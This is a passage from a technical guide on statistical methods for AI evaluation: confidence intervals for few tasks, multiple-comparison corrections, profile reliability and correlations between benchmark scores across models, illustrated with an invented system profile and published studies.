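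Miller's examples are mostly large tests, such as MATH with 5,000 questions and DROP with 9,622 in 588 groups. He calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions under plausible assumptions, and he advises writers of new tests to aim for at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that the textbook interval works with thousands of questions, and disagree with him mainly about tests with tens or a few hundred.

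One of Miller's examples falls in that range. He gives a fictional model a score of 83.6% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. The textbook interval is 77.9% to 89.3% and Wilson's is 77.2% to 88.5%, so the choice hardly matters. If the model had solved all 164, the textbook interval would have been a single point at 100%, while Wilson's would have reached down to 97.7%. The textbook interval is therefore safe only if there are a fair number of both successes and failures, however many questions the test has. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a size above which it always works. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe "cannot be trusted", because coverage varies erratically.

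When questions are grouped, Miller's adjustment needs a large number of groups. It can work with DROP's 588 passages, but with ten web tasks on four websites, it would have to estimate the variation between websites from only four of them.

### More refined bootstraps

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, keeps the same resamples as the percentile method but reads off different percentiles. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes a system for running large evaluations, explains how it chooses them:

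1. Find the share of resamples that score below the observed score. If it is far from half, shift both percentiles to correct the bias.
2. Leave out one task at a time and recompute the score. The pattern of these scores gives an "acceleration" factor, which corrects for skewness and for a standard error that changes with the true value.
3. Read the interval's ends at the adjusted percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

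BCa corrects for bias and skewness, but Hesterberg points out that it doesn't correct for narrowness or for error in the estimated spread. It also can't give a useful interval in the security domain. No resample there scores below zero, so the bias correction is infinite, and every percentile would be zero whatever the correction.

The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap t, corrects more, because it allows for both skewness and uncertainty in the spread. For each resample, the evaluator subtracts the observed score from the resample's score and divides by the resample's own standard error. The lower limit of the interval is the observed score minus its standard error times the 97.5th percentile of these ratios, which replaces the 1.96 in the textbook formula. The upper limit is calculated the same way with the 2.5th percentile, which replaces −1.96. Hesterberg tested the method on averages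 from a strongly skewed population, such as an evaluator might find in time or cost per task. The studentised bootstrap needed 101 observations to bring the miss rate on each side within a tenth of the intended 2.5%, while the percentile bootstrap needed 2,383 and the ordinary t interval 4,815.

It breaks down on pass-or-fail tasks. The coding domain has eight successes out of ten, so 10.7% of resamples contain ten successes. Their standard error is zero, which makes the ratio infinite. Because this happens in more than 2.5% of resamples, the 97.5th percentile is also infinite, and the interval has no lower end unless the software discards or adjusts those resamples.

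The figures are the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on simulated pass-or-fail data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 91% |
| BCa bootstrap | 68% | 79% | 93% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 60% | 74% | 88% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% |

BCa does no better than the percentile method until the samples are fairly large, and the studentised bootstrap does worse at every size. On data from real evaluations, coverage with 15 items was higher but the order was the same, with 86% for the percentile method, 83% for BCa and 73% for the studentised bootstrap. *Spark-LLM-Eval* describes BCa as having better coverage than the percentile method. That may hold for skewed scores on a fine scale, but it doesn't hold for a handful of passes and failures. The paper's system uses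 Wilson's interval for proportions.

Hesterberg also describes a simple correction for the percentile interval, which uses percentiles further out in the tails. With ten results, the evaluator takes the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. This helps with partial-credit scores, though coverage is still poor with five results, and it doesn't change the interval when all ten results are zero.

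### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian interval can change a good deal with the prior when there are few tasks. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common default and gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. After ten failures in ten tasks it becomes Beta(½, 10½), and the upper end of the 95% interval falls from 28.5% to 21.7%. Brown and colleagues recommend either this interval or Wilson's for small samples, but a system with a true rate of 25% would fail all ten tasks 5.6% of the time, and the Jeffreys interval would then exclude the true rate. After 100 failures in 100 tasks, the upper limits under the two priors are 3.6% and 2.5%, so the choice of prior matters much less.

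A stronger prior can outweigh the data. Suppose the evaluator believes that systems of this kind solve about half of all security tasks, and uses Beta(5, 5), which is equivalent to a uniform prior plus eight observations. After ten failures, the interval runs from 9% to 46%, with a mean of 25%. This estimate is sensible if the belief is well founded, but a reader who sees only the interval would not know that much of it came from the prior.

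Data from other systems can supply some of the missing information. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested six GPT models ten times on each of 50 questions, then used their success rates on each question to estimate where a new model ranked among them. The most likely rank stayed stable with as few as 20 questions, but with ten or fewer, no rank had a probability above 50%. The method assumes that all the models lie on a single scale of ability, so it can rank a model overall but would hide the unevenness that a profile is meant to record.

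For the security domain, an evaluator can report the limits from both default priors, 28.5% and 21.7%. If missing a dangerous ability would have serious consequences, the Clopper–Pearson limit of 30.8% is the better main figure, because its coverage is at least 95% for independent tasks, whatever the true rate.

### Choosing an interval

The choice of interval depends mainly on how the tasks are scored, how many there are and whether they come in groups. With fewer than about five tasks, the evaluator should report every result as well as the interval, because the interval will be very wide. Even if a system fails three tasks out of three, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate extends up to 71%.

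| Data | Suitable interval |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, one run per task | Wilson, or Bayesian with a stated prior |
| The same, but too narrow an interval would be costly | Clopper–Pearson |
| Partial credit or another fine scale, few tasks | Studentised bootstrap, or the expanded percentile interval |
| Repeated runs or grouped tasks, few tasks or groups | Bayesian model that includes the grouping |
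| Two systems on the same few pass-or-fail tasks | Paired Bayesian interval for the difference |
| Many hundreds of independent tasks or groups, scores away from 0% and 100% | Textbook interval, adjusted for any groups |

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first two rows. It found that Wilson intervals were slightly narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals and had slightly lower coverage, and it considers both reasonable. The studentised bootstrap is also risky for partial-credit tasks when nearly all of them end at zero or full marks, because they then behave much like pass-or-fail tasks.

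An interval with no width, or with an end below 0% or above 100%, means the method has failed. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in textbook intervals for a real tool-use test with 20 questions. If an interval ends exactly at the lowest or highest result in a tiny sample, there may be too few distinct resamples. If repeated runs have made an interval much narrower than one based on the number of tasks, the evaluator should check whether the calculation treated the runs as independent. If switching between default priors moves a Bayesian interval by many points, the domain needs more tasks before anyone relies on the interval's exact limits.

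## Testing whether a profile's peaks and troughs are real

Separate intervals for each domain don't show whether a system is better at one thing than another. That depends on the difference between two scores, which is noisier than either of them. Coding and data analysis use separate tasks, so there is no covariance to subtract and the two variances simply add. The invented system's 80% in coding has a standard error of 12.6 percentage points and its 40% in data analysis has one of 15.5, so the standard error of the difference is

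√(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) = 0.20

Coding leads by 40 points, or two standard errors. The textbook 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.8 to 79.2 points and only just excludes zero.

This is a rough normal approximation, and other methods give intervals that do include zero. The bootstrap percentile interval for the difference, with each domain's tasks resampled separately, runs from 0 to 80 points. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives −2 to 67. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, the probability of a gap at least this large if the system were equally good at both domains. Apart from gaps involving security, this is the largest gap in the profile, and even it is weak evidence of a real difference.

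### Correcting for ten comparisons

A profile of five domains has ten pairs to compare. If the system were equally good at all five, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" gap in about 29% of studies, assuming roughly normal and equally precise scores. A reader who picks out the highest peak and the lowest trough is in effect making all ten comparisons.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%:

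1. Test every pair and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, here 0.005.
3. If it is no larger than that, compare the next with 0.05/9, the one after with 0.05/8, and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure. That pair and all the remaining ones are unresolved.

The table shows the five smallest p-values in the invented profile, from Fisher's exact test.

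| Pair | Gap in points | p-value | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and security | 80 | 0.0007 | 0.0050 | Difference supported |
| Maths and security | 70 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 | Difference supported |
| Web use and security | 50 | 0.033 | 0.0063 | Unresolved, stop here |
| Data analysis and security | 40 | 0.087 | – | Unresolved |
| Coding and data analysis | 40 | 0.17 | – | Unresolved |

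Only two of the ten differences survive, and both involve security.

### Counting how often each domain comes first

An evaluator can also test a profile using rank frequencies, by repeatedly resampling the ten tasks within each domain and counting how often each of the five domains scores highest or lowest. In the invented profile, coding comes first on its own in 57% of resamples and maths in 20%. Web use or data analysis comes first in about 2.5%, and the rest are ties for first. Security comes last on its own in more than 99%.

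The bootstrap treats the observed gaps as the true ones, so these percentages are not the probabilities that a domain is truly first or last. If the system is equally good at two domains, their scores will still differ by at least one standard error of the difference in about a third of studies, and in those studies the higher-scoring domain will come out ahead in roughly 84% of resamples or more. Security's 99% is also inflated, because every resample contains the same ten failures. Drawing each domain's true rate from its Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior puts security last about 98% of the time, which is still strong evidence.

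Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested bootstrap intervals for a model's rank on simulated leaderboards of 10 and 30 models. The intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were truly tied. When some were tied, coverage fell to 66%. A tied model's interval should include every rank it shares, but the bootstrap tends to rank whichever model happened to score higher above the models tied with it.

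They build rank intervals from Holm-corrected pairwise tests instead, and coverage was at least 98% with or without ties. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The same method works for domains, using tests suited to separate sets of tasks. In the invented profile, coding and maths could each rank from first to fourth, web use and data analysis from first to fifth, and security from third to fifth.

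### Splitting the tasks in half

The whole shape of a profile can also be tested at once:

1. Divide each domain's tasks at random into two halves.
2. Score each half, which gives two profiles of the same system.
3. Correlate the two profiles across the domains.
4. Repeat with many random splits and take the median, because any single split is arbitrary.

If the same domains score high in both halves, the correlation r will be high. It understates the quality of the full profile, though, because each half has only half the tasks. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates what the correlation would be between two profiles of full length:

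2r/(1 + r)

The formula follows from the definition of reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences rather than measurement noise. If T is the variance of the lasting differences and E is the noise variance in a half-length profile, the correlation between halves, r, estimates T/(T + E). Doubling the number of tasks halves the noise variance, so the full profile's reliability is T/(T + E/2), which equals 2r/(1 + r). Halves that correlate at 0.5 imply a reliability of 0.67.

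With only five domains and five tasks in each half, the invented system's correlation between halves would vary a lot depending on the split. Comparing variances is a more direct way to estimate the profile's reliability. The five scores have a variance of 0.097, of which sampling noise accounts for about 0.019 on average, so reliability is about 0.80. Without security, the other four scores have a variance of 0.033, of which about 0.024 is noise, so reliability falls to 0.28. Nearly all the reliable variation in the profile is therefore the gap between security and the other domains, which a single reliability figure for all five would hide.

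Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes a similar correlation but uses it to test whether a profile keeps its shape after a delay or when the system loses its scaffold. Reynolds averages the correlations from several such changes using Fisher's transformation, which puts them on a scale better suited to averaging. The average is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so two unrelated profiles get 0.5. Noise alone could produce a low value, so the evaluator needs a retest under unchanged conditions for comparison.

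### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, applied several of these checks to 33 models. Each model answered 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with 250 questions from each of six domains, and stated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. A model's score in a domain is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so the profiles do not measure accuracy. A score of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness.

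Averaged over the models, confidence worked best on applied and professional questions, such as law and medicine (0.750), and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times within each combination of model and domain. The applied domain ranked first in every resample, while formal reasoning ranked in the bottom two in 93% and natural science in 92%. After Holm's correction, the applied domain scored significantly higher than four of the other five domains, all except factual recall. No other pair of domains differed significantly.

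Because all the models answered the same questions, a crossed bootstrap would be a stricter test of the 100% than resampling separately for each model.

The individual profiles were much less stable. In this table, the first two rows correlate scores across models, and the third correlates the six domain scores within each model.

| What Cacioli compared between halves | Median split-half correlation | After Spearman–Brown |
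|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Lead of applied questions over formal reasoning and science | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Six-domain profile | 0.16 | 0.27 |

A reliability of 0.27 means that nearly three-quarters of the variation within a typical profile is noise. The main cause is that the score compares right answers with wrong ones, and the models gave few wrong ones. The median was 20 errors in 250 questions per model and domain, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. An accuracy profile would have used all 250 answers equally and might have been steadier.

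For a test k times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula becomes kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). To raise the reliability from 0.27 to 0.80, Cacioli would need about eleven times as many questions, or around 2,700 per domain. Three of the six domains have fewer than 2,000 questions in all of MMLU.

Even the average ordering depends on the unit of analysis. Cacioli ranked 47 subjects by how well confidence worked in each. The seven applied subjects had a better average rank (19.6) than the eleven formal ones (28.8) and the nine scientific ones (21.1), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). With only seven applied subjects, the test could easily miss a real difference. Still, the average ordering applies to this mix of questions, and there is little evidence that it would hold for a new set of applied subjects.

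Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most striking individual profile, scoring 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on science. The two intervals are far apart, and Cacioli concludes that the gap is not sampling noise. But the science score depends on seven errors, and its interval is only 0.470 to 0.497. An interval that narrow probably means that all seven errors had the same very high confidence, so every resample looked alike, as with the invented system's ten security failures. One more error with low confidence would have raised the score to about 0.55, well outside the interval. The gap also needs a correction for selection, because the model stood out for having the widest spread of the 33.

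GLM-5, another model with an unusual profile, was retested three months later. On the 598 questions common to both runs, its six domains ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.77). This is evidence that the profile is stable when the same questions are rerun, but little evidence that it would hold on new ones. GLM-5's best domain in both runs was humanities, where its score depended on three errors in the first run and two in the second.

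One odd profile in the first version of the paper came from a data-processing error. GPT-oss-120B's confidence seemed almost uninformative, with an overall score of 0.530, because the program that read the answers found no confidence value in 980 of the 1,500 responses and filled in 50 each time. On the 518 usable responses, the score was 0.800. Resampling the original data would have redrawn the filled-in 50s too and produced an interval around the wrong value. Cacioli found the error by rerunning the analysis from the raw responses. The second version withdraws the claim about this model and a conclusion about training methods that depended on it.

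### Rankings that change with the subject

Rankings of models have the same problem with units. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, a companion paper by Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), compares 15 models on all 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 different prompts per question. It tests every pair of models in three ways. The average gap between two models is the same in all three, and only the estimate of its uncertainty changes.

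| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 570,000 | Every model has its own distinct rank |
| Prompt, averaged over all questions | 100 | Almost the same |
| Subject, averaged over its questions and prompts | 57 | Ranks overlap, and three models could be fourth from the top |

The first analysis treats 570,000 answers as independent, although each question appears 100 times. The second shows that the ranking would hold up under other, similar prompts. Only the third allows for other subjects, and it leaves the order less certain. Having fewer subjects than prompts doesn't fully explain this uncertainty, because the results stayed consistent when Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the second analysis with 57 randomly chosen prompts.

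Treating subjects as units assumes that the 57 resemble a random sample of subjects, but they were not chosen at random. The analysis still shows how much the ranking depends on which subjects are included, which is the unevenness that a profile records.

Individual subjects varied widely in how well they distinguished the models. Several groups of models could be told apart in clinical knowledge, but almost none could in virology. Neuhof and Benjamini set aside 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative because at least 14 of the 15 models could be in the top three. They used part of the allowed error rate for this selection so that the final intervals stayed valid.

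They also showed that a real gap can be too small to matter. When they required models to differ by more than two percentage points, the rank intervals overlapped even when they treated each answer as a unit. A profile's readers can set a similar margin before looking at the scores. They don't need to establish that a 5-point difference between web use and data analysis is real if it would not change any decision.

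### When a domain score adds to the total

Exam boards face a similar problem with subscores, which are separate scores for parts of a test. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) took results from an American test for prospective primary-school teachers and divided its questions into three forms of roughly equal difficulty, each with ten maths and ten science questions.

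On the first form, 384 people scored 8 in maths and 4 in science, the same scores the invented system got in coding and data analysis. On the second form, 68% of them did better in maths, 16% tied and about 15% did better in science. Their average lead in maths shrank from 4 questions to 1.6. Test-takers in general scored 0.8 higher in maths, which accounts for half of that remaining lead. Of the 373 people who scored 5 in maths and 7 in science on the first form, only about half did better in science on either of the other two forms.

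Under Haberman's (2008) test, a subscore is worth reporting only if the observed subscore predicts a person's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is what the person would average over endless similar tests. Haberman measures how much each predictor reduces the squared error, as a fraction of the error from predicting the group average for everyone. For the observed subscore, this fraction equals its reliability.

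On the full teachers' test, with 30 questions per subject, the reductions were as follows.

| Subject | Predicting from the subscore | Predicting from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Maths | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the maths subscore passes. The total score can do better than a subscore because it uses four times as many questions, and people who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. In a survey of 25 tests that Sinharay and colleagues describe, 16 had no subscore that passed. Simulations suggested that, to pass, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation of less than about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correction for noise.

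Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offer a shortcut based on simulated exams. If r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its noise-corrected correlation with the rest of the test, the subscore adds information when

1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂ > 1

In the teachers' test, the ten-question subscores had reliabilities of 0.46 to 0.60. With a reliability of 0.5, the correlation would have to be below about 0.6. The equation agreed with Haberman's test on all twelve subscores in the two worked examples, but nobody has fitted it to AI systems, so it can only be a rough guide for them.

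The test can't be applied to the invented system alone, because reliabilities and correlations describe differences between test-takers. An evaluator with results from thirty systems could apply a simple version by splitting the tasks in half and predicting each system's coding score in the second half, once from its coding score in the first half and once from its total score there. If the total predicted better, a buyer who wanted to know how well a system codes should look at the total. The combined score was the better predictor in the teachers' test, where science scores on one form correlated 0.42 with science scores on another and 0.50 with that other form's combined maths and science score.

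The result of Haberman's test depends on which systems are in the group. If some are strong at everything and others weak at everything, the total will predict most domains well and few subscores will pass. The same tasks might yield useful subscores among closely matched systems. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that the test also ignores sampling variability. With thirty systems, the evaluator could resample them to see how often the coding score beats the total. Passing the test still wouldn't show that coding is a separate ability.

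### What to claim when only the extremes are stable

The invented profile supports the claim that, on tasks like these, the system does better at coding and maths than at security. It doesn't support a ranking of the four domains other than security. The evaluator also can't sort the domains into tiers, because the web use score can't be statistically distinguished from the higher coding score or the lower security score. A report could give all five scores with their intervals, state the two supported differences and list the domains in alphabetical order, so that the layout doesn't imply a ranking.

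A stable average across models doesn't justify a claim about any one of them. The applied domain ranked first in every resample of Cacioli's average, but in only 15 of the 33 individual models. Someone deploying one of those models could not assume that it follows the average pattern, but could use the average as a reason to check the model's confidence separately on formal and scientific questions.

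If a decision depends on the middle of the profile, the evaluator needs far more tasks. Suppose the system's true rates are 50% in web use and 40% in data analysis, as observed. Detecting that gap 80% of the time would take about 385 tasks in each domain, and correcting for the other nine comparisons would raise that number.

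## Correlations between tasks when few models are compared

A correlation between coding and maths ability measures whether models with high coding scores also tend to have high maths scores, so estimating it requires several models, not just one model's profile. Each model contributes one pair of scores, so the sample size is the number of models, however many tasks each score is based on.

Suppose the evaluator gives the same ten coding tasks and ten maths tasks to seven more models. Model A is the original system.

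| Model | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 5 |
| F | 7 | 8 |
| G | 6 | 5 |
| H | 2 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.74. Eight models are far too few to conclude from this that coding and maths draw on much the same ability.

### Fisher's transformation

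Sampling error is lopsided for strong correlations, because no correlation can exceed 1. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale so that the error becomes roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, whatever the true correlation.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which transforms to z = 0.929. If a correlation of this size came from ten models, the standard error of z would be 1/√7 = 0.378, and the 95% interval for z would run from 0.188 to 1.670. This corresponds to correlations from 0.19 to 0.93.

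| Number of models | 95% interval around 0.73 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.43 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.62 to 0.81 |

The formula is only rough with five models, but a more exact one wouldn't rescue so small a sample.

Testing each model on a thousand tasks per domain would measure those models' scores precisely, but it would not narrow the intervals around these correlations, because it would give no information about other models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, scored 28 models on about 330 questions each. That makes some 9,240 results, but the sample size for its correlations across models is still 28. The study resampled the models to see how much the correlations depend on which ones it tested, and notes that this "does not increase the cross-model N".

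Counting pairs of models can also make a sample look larger than it is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) analyses 703 pairs, but they come from 38 models, each appearing in 37 pairs. Its bootstrap therefore resamples the models and rebuilds the pairs each time.

Published intervals are often as wide as Fisher's formula suggests. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), 14 models' accuracies on two reasoning tests, CogniLoad and GSM8K, had a rank correlation of 0.59, with a bootstrap interval from 0.04 to 0.93. For GSM8K and a third test, ProofWriter, the correlation was 0.30, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.71.

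A correlation can be estimated more precisely from a few models when it is close to 1. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compared short versions of three search benchmarks with the originals, using 18 to 24 models, and the lower ends of the three intervals for the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.92. A short version should rank models much as the original does, but two different domains will seldom agree that closely.

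### How many models are enough

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, simulated how a correlation changes as a sample grows one case at a time. They created populations of a million cases with known correlations and drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 cases from each. In every sample, they recalculated the correlation after each new case, starting with the twentieth, and noted the sample size from which it stayed within 0.10 of the true value.

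When the true correlation was 0.7, the estimate had settled in 80% of the samples by 65 cases and in 95% by 129. When it was 0.2, it took 238 cases for the estimate to settle in 80% of the samples. The paper's advice that samples should approach 250 is based on the weak correlations typical of personality research, which average about 0.21. In a real example from the paper, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274.

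Schönbrodt and Perugini meant to measure the margin of 0.10 on Fisher's scale, but a misplaced parenthesis in their original code left it on the ordinary correlation scale. The corrected code, which nicebread posted in *corEvol*, gives both sets of results. On Fisher's scale, 80% of samples settle by about 260 cases whatever the true correlation, because the standard error there depends only on the sample size. This standard is much stricter for strong correlations. Around 0.7, the estimate must stay between 0.65 and 0.75 instead of between 0.6 and 0.8. The published correction argues for the ordinary scale, and the ordinary-scale figure of 65 cases is probably more useful for an evaluator who wants to tell 0.6 from 0.8.

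Most evaluators also don't need the estimate to stay within the margin once it gets there as more models are added. By Fisher's formula, a single study of about 45 independent models would have an 80% chance of estimating a true correlation of 0.7 to within 0.10.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, recommend using at least ten models, and preferably more, to compare benchmarks. They analysed more than 50 benchmarks, using results up to January 2024, and measured how agreement between pairs of benchmarks changed with the subset of models used. The correlation between LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, two tests of chatbots, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. Ten is best treated as a bare minimum, because with ten models the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.73 still runs from 0.19 to 0.93.

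The type of correlation also matters, so a single cut-off for "high agreement" can't serve for all of them. Perlitz and colleagues used both Pearson's and Kendall's correlations, and Kendall's values were consistently lower. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For scores that follow bell curves, a Pearson correlation of 0.73 corresponds to about 0.52 on Kendall's measure and 0.71 on Spearman's, which is Pearson's applied to ranks.

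### How noise weakens a correlation

Luck on the coding tasks normally has nothing to do with luck on the maths tasks. It adds to the variance of each set of scores but not, on average, to their covariance, so the observed correlation shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.30, or about 0.49. Reliabilities that low are realistic for small domains. If models' true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, ten tasks give a reliability of about 0.5.

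Using ten times as many tasks would raise the two reliabilities to 0.91 and 0.94 and the expected correlation from 0.49 to 0.83. But with only ten models, the interval around 0.83 would still run from 0.42 to 0.96.

An evaluator who can't add tasks can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This correction, which Spearman published in 1904, also magnifies the sampling error. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.49 has an interval from −0.20 to 0.86. After the correction, the interval runs from −0.36 to 1.56, well above the maximum possible correlation of 1, even without counting error in the reliabilities.

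The correction is most useful for checking whether noise could explain a weak correlation. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. Eight of the tests had split-half reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. The average rank correlation among those eight was 0.25, and the correction raised it only to 0.29, so noise explains little of the disagreement. With only 15 models, though, the average is imprecise, and its interval, allowing for the choice of models, was 0.00 to 0.50.

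Noise can also raise a correlation if it affects both domains at once. If a faulty scaffold crashes one model in both coding and maths, both of its scores fall, and the correction would increase the resulting error.

### How the range of models changes a correlation

Suppose a model's score in each domain is its general strength plus a strength specific to that domain. The specific strengths are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If general strength has a standard deviation of G points across models, the correlation between the two domains is

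G²/(G² + 10²)

Among models from several years, G might be 20, which gives a correlation of 0.80. Among the leading models of a single month, G might be 5, which gives a correlation of 0.20. The tasks and the specific strengths are the same in both cases.

In the invented data, Model H produces most of the correlation between coding and maths, which falls from 0.74 to −0.04 without it. The other seven models differ by at most three tasks in each domain, and those with higher coding scores don't tend to have higher maths scores. Fisher's interval for all eight models is 0.06 to 0.95, which appears to rule out zero, but the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and Model H's extreme scores break that assumption. Spearman's correlation is only 0.35 because it uses ranks, so Model H counts as last in both domains regardless of how far behind it is.

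Real benchmarks show the same pattern. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less on models with neighbouring ranks than on the same number of models drawn at random, especially in small sets, and that they almost never agree on the top three. In the persuasion study, the average correlation was 0.35 among ten mostly smaller models that the researchers ran themselves and 0.00 among the five frontier models. General capability explained some of the agreement. Two of the tests correlated at 0.56, but the correlation fell to −0.01 once Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the part of each ranking that general capability predicted.

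The zero correlation among frontier models calls for some caution, because it comes from five models while the reliabilities come from all fifteen. Reliability is normally lower among models of similar strength, because their real differences are smaller relative to the noise. Noise could therefore explain more of the disagreement between tasks among frontier models than it does across all fifteen.

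How wide a range of models to compare depends on the question. A researcher studying how abilities have grown together over the years needs a wide range, but a manager choosing between this year's leading models needs to know how the domains are related among just those models. Perlitz and colleagues suggest reporting agreement for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, so that readers can find the range they care about.

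Correlations also depend on how models are selected. In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared how widely developers use AI agents with how favourably people write about them. The correlation was weakly positive among 36 agents but became −0.29 when they added 14 more. Fisher's formula gives an interval of −0.53 to −0.01 around the second value, so the sign could change again. Among the 11 agents with published scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bugs, use correlated strongly and negatively with capability. Gao and colleagues warn that this subset has too many capable closed-source agents, whose use they could not measure and recorded as zero.

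### Models from the same family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some are modified copies of others. A second model from a family therefore adds less information than a model from elsewhere. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) lists 58 or 59 Qwen models on a single leaderboard, and 19 or 20 from each of four other families. A correlation across all of them would use more than 130 models but only five families.

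Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, correlated 15 benchmarks across 11 models. They count four model families, but nine of the models have Qwen in their names, including all three from DeepSeek, which are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. The models range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each benchmark's average Kendall correlation with the others in its domain was between 0.52 and 0.79. The wide range of sizes probably raises these figures, and the family ties make them less certain than they would be with 11 independent models.

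The design effect used earlier for repeated runs gives a rough idea of the loss, but its formula is for an average. A correlation is built from products of two scores, so the figure to use in place of the single intraclass correlation is roughly the product of the intraclass correlations in the two domains.

If 30 models come from six families of five, and the intraclass correlation is 0.6 in both domains, the design effect is about 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44, which leaves the equivalent of 12 independent models. The interval around a correlation of 0.73 then widens from 0.50–0.86 to 0.27–0.92. Because evaluators seldom know the correlation within groups, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends using the number of groups as the main guide to sample size. With the six families as the sample size, the interval would be −0.20 to 0.97.

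### Resampling models, families and tasks

An evaluator can check how much a correlation depends on the models and on the tasks as follows:

1. Bootstrap the models, keeping each model's two scores together, and take the 95% percentile interval for the correlation.
2. If some models are related, repeat the analysis drawing whole families.
3. Separately, keep the models fixed and redraw the tasks within each domain, using the same draw for every model. Record how much the correlation varies.
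4. Leave out one model at a time, then one family at a time, and report the lowest and highest correlations.

In the invented data, leaving out any model except H gives a correlation between 0.71 and 0.81. The bootstrap over models also shows that the correlation depends on Model H. About 34% of resamples don't include Model H, and their correlations scatter around −0.04, far below most of the others. A histogram of the resamples would show this gap better than an interval.

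A single score can change the average correlation even in a larger table. In the persuasion study, Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on a test of whether it could get another model to say a codeword, because it refused every game. Dropping that score, out of 120 in the eight reliable tests, raised the average correlation by 0.05.

The bootstrap over models is unreliable when there are very few models. With five, nearly 10% of resamples contain only two different models. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation in these resamples is exactly 1 or −1, or undefined if the two models tie in one of the domains. The interval will often end at exactly 1 for this reason alone.

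Resampling a handful of families has similar problems. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) resampled five data sets as whole clusters and got narrow intervals for its correlations. The paper warns that the narrow intervals reflect how similar the five data sets were and are not evidence of a large effective sample. It relies instead on whether the result appears within each data set and still holds when one is left out.

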